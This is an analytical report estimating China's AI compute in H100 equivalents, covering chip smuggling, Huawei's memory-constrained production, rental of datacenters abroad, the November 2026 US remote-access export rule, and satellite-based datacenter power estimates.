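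A single news story can change these figures substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public. By November 2026, the US government had also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. According to ChinaTalk, the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, compared with the $4.6 billion of imports known when Epoch AI made its list. The larger purchases leave room for more diversion but don't prove that it happened.

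Trade records provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on dealers or indictments. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. The gap may include other kinds of server, and it probably overlaps with the Megaspeed case, since Megaspeed's datacenters are in Malaysia. Even so, a smuggled total well below 200,000 H100e seems unlikely.

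Researchers who look for individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. As Tom's Hardware points out, this count includes only records that name the chips, and smugglers have good reason to mislabel their shipments.

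### Why memory limits Chinese production

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had made chips totaling about 904,000 H100e. Huawei accounted for 701,000 of that, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head accounted for 70,500 and Cambricon for 44,000. The figures for several smaller makers stop in mid-2025. The uncertainty interval for the total is fairly narrow because the companies report their sales, but the estimate relies on their stated specifications, and the chips may perform worse in practice.

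Much of this hardware is only partly Chinese. A 910C consists of two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in violation of US export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought them through a shell company called Sophgo.

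Most of the memory came from Korea. The US announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month, and between those dates Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

China can replace the dies more easily than the memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have the capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. They call this estimate conservative, and 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but they thought Huawei would complete only 805,000 chips because it would not have enough memory. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

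Huawei's recent designs support this explanation. Its 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory and has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei would have little reason to design the chip this way if it had high-bandwidth memory to spare. Die production has problems too, because SMIC's yields are poor. Huawei cut each die from about 665 square millimetres on the 910C to about 400 on the 950, which Epoch AI thinks was a way to lose fewer dies to defects.

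Because memory is the limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for 2026 by adding up the memory it can get. The total is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

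For the stockpile figure, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. A fifth of the chips fail in packaging, so making these used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. Memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000.

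Epoch AI calls that last number highly speculative. It assumed that all above-normal revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed, because the two companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other routes.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% using the extremes of the intervals.

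Patel and colleagues forecast far fewer chips for 2026 than Epoch AI, only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, all using Chinese memory. They left out smuggled memory, expected the Korean stockpile to be gone, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone is almost the same, at 240,000 chips. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because a 910C needs eight stacks of memory and a 950DT needs four larger ones. Epoch AI therefore reaches a similar number of chips with about half as many stacks.

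The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates how Huawei would compare with Nvidia if Huawei did extremely well. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which would provide 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power. The 2025 assumption was meant to be double the highest public estimate, but it matches Patel and colleagues' count. The 2026 assumption is half a million chips higher than Epoch AI's forecast, but it would still leave Huawei with about the same share of Nvidia's output.

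The Institute for Progress has the lowest forecast. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites its forecast that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, and even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

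How fast chip output grows after 2026 depends largely on CXMT. The company has started making HBM3, a generation of memory that Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Better yields would raise chip output only slowly at first. If CXMT and XMC supplied twice as much memory in 2026 as Epoch AI expects, Huawei could make another 240,000 950DTs, adding about 120,000 H100e.

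Epoch AI expects CXMT to use about three times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory by 2028 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year using only Chinese memory. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could provide, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

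### From 2 million to 4.6 million

Epoch AI says that 660,000 smuggled H100e make up a third of China's compute, which implies that about 2 million H100e were inside the country at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's count without remote access is 1.8 million, or 2 million with the higher smuggling figure. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took most of its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the compute that China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e including remote access, though its author considers this method less precise.

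Uncertainty about smuggling alone means China could have had anywhere from about 1.7 million H100e, at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, to about 3 million, at the high end.

On paper, 2 million H100e is about five times what the guessed pre-training run for Claude Mythos 5 would need to finish in 100 days. But China's best training hardware, the H800s and the smuggled chips (mostly Hoppers and Blackwells), makes up only about 780,000 H100e of that total. The rest is mainly older A100s, H20s and Chinese chips. About 85% of the 780,000 was smuggled, so it is also the part of China's stock that outsiders know least about.

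The stock has grown quickly since then. In October 2026, ServerNews reported an Institute for Progress estimate that China had access to 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of them remotely. Smuggled chips made up a fifth of the total, or about 920,000 H100e, according to Hindustan Times. That leaves about 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese production together.

These figures fit the older ones reasonably well. ChinaTalk counted 1.37 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese chips. Huawei would add 880,000 in 2026 if Epoch AI is right, and other Chinese makers would add about 220,000 if Huawei keeps its 80% share of domestic production, which brings the total to about 2.5 million. With the Institute's own low range for Huawei, the total would be only 1.6 to 1.9 million, so the Institute has presumably raised that estimate or counted chips that others missed.

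ChinaTalk's newer model, from November 2026, implies an even larger total of around 6 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up roughly a fifth of China's compute, and that the rented clusters suitable for frontier training amounted to about 1.2 million H100e. The implied total is about 1.4 million H100e more than the Institute's 4.6 million, and that difference equals most of the compute ChinaTalk thought was inside China in April.

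Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 through 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so the 2 million inside China were about a tenth of the world's stock. The amount inside China had risen to 3.6 million by late 2026, according to the Institute's figures. If Nvidia ships the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects for 2026, the world's stock will reach at least 43 million and China's share will fall to about 8%, even though the compute inside China grew by 80% in a year.

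## Do chips count if they are rented abroad or controlled by another country?

About a million of the H100e in these totals are in datacenters outside China. Chinese companies rent them over the internet, an arrangement known as remote access. Whether these chips belong in the count depends on where they are, who owns them and who can switch them off.

The chips at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia clearly count toward China's total, because Huawei owns them, they are in China, and no foreign government can order them shut off. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus holds 81,000 H100e. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about seven times as large. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its capacity at 584,000 H100e, based on satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown.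 Such images help in estimating how much computing a site can do, but they show almost nothing about who is paying for it.

Leaving out rented chips would exclude much of China's best training hardware from the estimate. In ChinaTalk's April count, rented chips provided more computing power than the H800s and smuggled chips inside China, which totaled 780,000 H100e. If the rented chips are mostly H100s and Blackwells, as in the cases reporters have described, more than half of the hardware best suited to training was abroad.

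### How Chinese companies train abroad

In the usual arrangement, a company from outside China buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a third country and leases them to a Chinese developer, whose engineers use them remotely. The trained model is a file of parameters that the engineers can copy to China.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models this way in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarized by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources said that training had moved steadily offshore since April 2025, when Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) also describes a $1.2 billion deal between Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider, and a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

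The best-described case is a cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani Cloud will formally own and operate the machines, which cost around $2.5 billion. Aolani said it had about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it isn't clear who is funding the expansion. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that investors set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and that it had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

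The table converts the reported deals at about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Customer | Country | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 38,000 |
| ByteDance (under consideration) | Indonesia | 7,000 | 18,000 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 6,000 |

The Aolani cluster could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months if ByteDance used it for nothing else. But ByteDance also wants to use the chips to serve customers outside China, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue. INF Tech's chips would need seven years for the same run.

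Oracle, an American company, may be ByteDance's largest supplier. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's business with ByteDance turned Johor into the world's second-largest AI hub.

All this was generally legal, because export law deals with things that cross borders and a rented chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice widely cited. In October 2023 BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address whether renting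 out a chip's computing power counted.

In May 2025, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could end up on the Entity List, the US list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Chinese companies could still rent chips for ordinary commercial training. Nvidia defended the Aolani deal by saying the rules were designed to allow such arrangements, and in May 2026 Tan still described renting as perfectly legal, even from a datacenter inside the United States.

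### How much China rents

The reported deals add up to about 150,000 H100e, far below any estimate of the total. Cassia King tried to set upper and lower limits on that total in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (The Substrate, May 2026) and got a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e.

The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. He then subtracts the compute that cloud companies set aside for frontier developers, which leaves 11 million. Sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's remaining customers, lowers the figure to about 9 million.

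For the lower bound, King works from the other end, with what journalists, press releases and earnings calls have reported about Chinese rentals.

The range is so wide because the upper bound of 9 million counts all the compute that anyone could rent commercially, while the lower bound of 670,000, about 7% of that, counts only the Chinese demand that has become public. China could be using all 9 million only if no other customer in the world rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

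The true figure was probably somewhat higher, since the press must have missed some rentals. The figures from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress range from about 1 to 1.2 million. None of these estimates comes from the providers' own records. King says the providers don't share those records with the public or, as far as she knows, with the US government.

If Chinese companies rented the whole Nusajaya campus, it alone would account for 87% of King's lower bound. If they rented none of it, they would have to be renting several other large clusters for the estimates to hold. Malaysia may soon collect better data. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions a plan to make datacenters there disclose their chip imports and power use.

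Cloud providers could answer much of this question. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that they already have most of the information needed to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much compute a customer uses, without reading the customer's data. ChinaTalk recommends that Washington gain visibility into the providers' operations even if it does not restrict them.

### The November 2026 rule

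On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to restrict remote access. The announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

The central provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to knowingly export advanced chips to a datacenter that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies when the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, as with a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

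"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, or five racks of the kind Aolani planned to install. Aolani ordered 500 racks. A datacenter just under the limit could do about 2.6e24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% efficiency, or a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule adds up the capacity of linked datacenters, so splitting the work among many small sites doesn't avoid the limit if they operate as one pool.

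Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a datacenter refuses to provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad, because an installed chip can need a new authorization when its use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

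A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS cites the risk of diversion, and smuggling cases such as the alleged one at Megaspeed presumably contributed to that concern.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Datacenters that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. A 100-day training run that began on 19 November would have ten days left at that deadline.

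BIS will review applications case by case and could approve many of them, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. This exemption matters to a company like ByteDance, but it covers only compute used exclusively for that purpose. Datacenters that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that wants to expand more than one content with its current chips.

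The largest gap is in the United States. A chip in an American datacenter hasn't been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent there. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would cover both kinds of rental by treating remote access as an export.

BIS had supported that bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and that support makes the rule easier to challenge in court. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence wherever a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a datacenter's compute. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

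Earlier in November, without waiting for the courts, Nvidia told datacenter operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Chinese developers and the datacenters they leave behind

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company's Hunyuan models would train more slowly and that updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. ChinaTalk credited T-Head with only 70,500 H100e in April, less than the single cluster that ByteDance arranged through Aolani.

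These companies are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones. Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot are in a weaker position because they make no profit and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, had been confident that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable before early 2027. An analyst at Morningstar now calls stalling "an existential risk" for companies without another source of income.

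So far these are statements and predictions made within weeks of the rule. Executives also have reasons to blame delays on Washington. A fall in the size or frequency of new Chinese models during 2027 would be better evidence, though it could have other causes.

The chips will stay in Malaysia and its neighbours. According to Tan, Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's capacity on contracts of five to seven years, so owners who expected rent into the 2030s may have to replace their main customers by February. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) already listed stranded capacity in Malaysia as a concern when the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

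The surplus could be at most about 1 million H100e, the Institute for Progress's figure for everything that China rents. It will be smaller if BIS grants licences or owners find other customers. American companies are the most likely customers, since they are short of compute and exempt from the new licence requirement for the region. If they took over the chips, the United States would gain as much compute as China lost, so the gap between the two countries would grow by twice that amount.

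### Should the United States restrict renting?

Supporters of restriction argue that it makes little sense to forbid a company to buy a chip but let it rent the same chip by the hour. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar says the rule will help protect America's lead in AI. Supporters also cite military uses, for which remote computing is often good enough. An army can analyse intelligence on a chip in another country, though it wouldn't want to guide a weapon with one.

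One objection to regulating chip rentals, which Tan sets out, is that individual rentals are small. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are far too few for a frontier run, but ByteDance's 36,000 are not. Large customers also account for most of the compute, so the objection is a better argument for regulating only rentals above a certain size than for regulating none.

Retaliation is a more serious worry. When Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American arms industry needs. Opponents also argued that cutting off remote access was more useful as a threat, since Washington could do it only once. Washington has now done it, although it could still bargain over licences.

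Restrictions may also encourage China to make its own chips, and this is already happening. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. But that share will rise if imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Restrictions may also push other countries to buy Chinese chips, though this looks unlikely for several years because China doesn't have enough for itself.

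US law allows the government to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that trains on their machines may reveal what it is doing. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent in third countries. The November rule restricts foreign datacenters but leaves American ones open, which gives those companies a reason to move to the US, where Washington can watch them most easily. It is unclear whether BIS intended this.

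Washington can now interrupt the supply, and that matters more than the dispute when estimating what China can train. Rented chips should count in an estimate of what Chinese companies could do with American consent, but not in one of what the Chinese state could do against American opposition. Excluding them reduces the Institute for Progress's total from 4.6 million H100e to 3.6 million. The lower figure is the relevant one for most security questions, because a frontier run takes months and an operator can end a customer's access in minutes.

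### The Gulf states, Europe and Russia

The Gulf states have money and energy, but the US government decides how many American chips they get. It has long required licences to export advanced chips to most of the Middle East. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only pre-approved entities. The US government can therefore choose who owns and operates a cluster there, as well as how large it is.

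The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar logic. It limited each country in its middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if the country adopted matching export controls. A run the size of Grok 4's would take almost ten months with 50,000 H100s and almost five with 100,000. But Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that a country could exceed its cap by using cloud companies that the US government had vetted. American officials were evidently willing to allow large clusters in the Gulf as long as a trusted company ran them. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November.

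In March 2025, about 10% of the computing performance found in Pilz and colleagues' survey was outside the United States and China. If the same share applied to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year, the European Union, Britain, Japan, the Gulf, Malaysia and all other countries would together have roughly 2 million H100e. The 380,000 H100s in the guess for Claude Mythos 5 would be almost a fifth of that. A European government would therefore need a large part of the continent's AI chips for a single run, and many of those chips belong to American cloud companies.

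Russia is in a weaker position than China. It belongs to the same embargoed group, so it also needs American licences to import advanced chips and faces the same limit on renting, but it has no chip supply comparable to Huawei's.

### When would seizing chips help?

On paper, Malaysia could already match a frontier run. The Nusajaya campus has enough computing power to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 25 days, or one of the size guessed for Mythos 5 in about 65. The government doesn't control those chips in any everyday sense, but it controls the land, roads and electricity supply, and it could send in the police.

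A state that took over a foreign operator's datacenter would have a building full of connected, powered chips, but it would still need training data, software and people who have run a large cluster before. Meta's Llama 3 run kept breaking down even with the company's own engineers in charge. The operator could lock its accounts before leaving, though engineers with physical access could probably erase the servers and start again. Built-in locks on the chips, which researchers have proposed, would make that harder. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, but location tracking alone can't disable a chip.

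The larger consequences of seizing an American company's chips would come later. BIS already threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a place on the Entity List for countries that merely tolerate evasion of its rule, and a government that seized chips could expect at least as much. It would also lose its supply of replacements. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a campus that could complete one in two months would, without new chips, need about ten months to match the largest run a year later.

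Seizure makes most sense for a state that already has a capable developer, needs one particular model and cares little about future imports. China comes closest to that description, but the chips it rents are in other countries, and it could take them only with the host country's help. It has little need to seize chips inside China, because Chinese companies own most of them and the government can pressure those companies directly.

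## What do buildings, power supply and official statistics show?

Counts of the chips inside China come mostly from sales records, company statements and smuggling cases. Large datacenters provide another kind of evidence because they are visible in commercial satellite images. The Chinese government also publishes a national total for AI compute. Both can be compared with the Institute for Progress's figure of 3.6 million H100e inside China in late 2026.

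### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an AI datacenter has large cooling units on its roof or along its walls. Epoch AI looks for these in satellite images, together with rows of diesel backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. This combination distinguishes an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory.

Analysts then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the heat that each unit can remove. The power available to the computing equipment, called IT power, follows from that:

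IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. A second formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts takes up 1,740 watts of the building's supply.

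The first formula has done well in the few cases where someone could check it. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value, and Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

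The method can also reveal exaggerated claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his AI company's datacenter in Memphis, was the first training cluster to reach a gigawatt. According to ITC.ua, Epoch AI found only enough cooling for about 350 MW. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site at 946 MW, still below a gigawatt.

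### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger campus used satellite images to work out roughly when each building started operating. Spinning fans leave coloured smudges in the images, and Epoch AI saw these on Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. The estimate for the campus rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e when Building 5 opened, so an estimate only three months old could have been about half the current one.

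Four buildings on the campus, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, have the dense cooling that AI chips need, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI assumes that servers fill only 76% of the racks, the reported occupancy for the surrounding Horinger New Area. That reduces the 286 MW to 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use once the last one opens, probably in late December. The three already running account for 170 MW.

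Epoch AI estimates that those 170 MW power about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 1,500 watts per chip. This is plausible because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend processors, draws about 559 kilowatts at peak, according to Tom's Hardware, which is 1,456 watts per processor. The 910Cs and 910Bs together make up the campus's 81,000 H100e.

Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e, so Horinger has 7% of its compute. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, the whole Huawei campus would take about six months to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, while Colossus 2 would take about two weeks.

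Epoch AI checked the 286 MW cooling estimate against the campus substation, which can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. The three figures measure slightly different things, because a substation also has to power the cooling equipment and companies sometimes install too few generators to cover the full load. But the lowest is only about a quarter below the highest, so the cooling estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

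The weakest step in the Horinger estimate is the 76% occupancy figure, which describes a whole district. Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier. The substation, generators and cooling towers indicate how much equipment the buildings could support, but not how many racks contain servers. If every rack were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e, and if half were full, about 53,000.

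The type of chip is a bigger problem at sites where the owner could have bought from several suppliers. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner is thought to have bought a few months earlier. That is safe enough for Huawei, which uses its own chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a larger campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and an estimated 123,000 H100e. The estimate assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as their owner but marks this as speculative. The same buildings would have about 42,000 H100e with Nvidia's H20s and about 250,000 with smuggled Blackwells.

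Epoch AI infers chip types from sales, so its building estimates aren't a fully independent check on its supply estimates. But they still give an upper limit on how many chips of a given type a site could hold.

### Why electricity is a poor guide to compute

The table compares five sites using Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for the CoreWeave site come from Globaïa's (2026) copy of the Epoch AI dataset, and those for Zhangbei come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

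| Site | Country | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| CoreWeave Dalton | United States | Nvidia B300 | 28 | 32,000 | 1,150 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

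Zhangbei uses as much power as Horinger but has less than half the compute. CoreWeave's site in Georgia matches Zhangbei's compute with a sixth of the power. The two campuses with 910Cs also differ by about a sixth. Their hardware is nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from Epoch AI's assumptions.

Estimates of the equipment also suggest that Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, according to Xataka. The CloudMatrix 384 is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's comparable system, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, but draws nearly four times as much power. It therefore uses a little over twice as much electricity per calculation.

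China can supply the extra electricity. According to Ma, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 51 GW in the United States. If all 3.6 million H100e inside China were as inefficient as Horinger, they would need about 7.6 GW, or up to 10.6 GW with cooling and other losses. Running continuously, they would use about 1% of the more than 9,000 terawatt-hours that China generates each year. Because chips and memory are the limit, a new power line or wind farm is weak evidence that more compute is coming.

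The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab shows how fast the buildings can go up. Envision, a wind turbine maker, built the first 120 MW in less than a year and plans 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027 for two internet companies it hasn't named. SemiAnalysis visited the campus and put its cost at a fifth of what comparable American projects cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. ChinaTalk estimates a much smaller saving, with a 400 MW datacenter costing $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States.

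Envision wants its own wind farms to supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. The farms have a capacity of 420 MW, and turbines in Ulanqab produce 35–40% of their maximum on average. That comes to 147–168 MW, or 61–70% of the 240 MW that the two phases are expected to need, so the plan looks realistic.

Filling the halls with chips is harder. With the hardware used at Horinger, 800 MW would power about 380,000 H100e. With Nvidia's Blackwells, it would power more than 900,000, close to the total at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which has about the same power. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has also finished a 1 GW datacenter for Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, filling the Galaxy and Z.ai sites would take about 860,000 H100e, nearly all of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

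TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia. They would occupy part of a gigawatt-scale project, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's projection for a future Horinger building implies that each 950DT provides about half an H100e and uses 1.8 kilowatts. At that rate, 160,000 chips would use about 280 MW and provide 78,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

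Investment plans are even weaker evidence. In Inner Mongolia, projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026). Huawei's campus at Wuhu, west of Shanghai, is further along, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027. It is part of a "data island" that Huawei will share with China's three big telecom companies. Tom's Hardware describes its goal as faster inference for people in nearby cities, so much of the campus's compute may go to serving users even if it opens on time.

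### China's official totals

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports compute for AI, which it calls intelligent computing capacity, in exaflops (here, 1e18 operations per second). At a press conference on 21 April 2026, vice minister Zhang Yunming said this capacity was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March.

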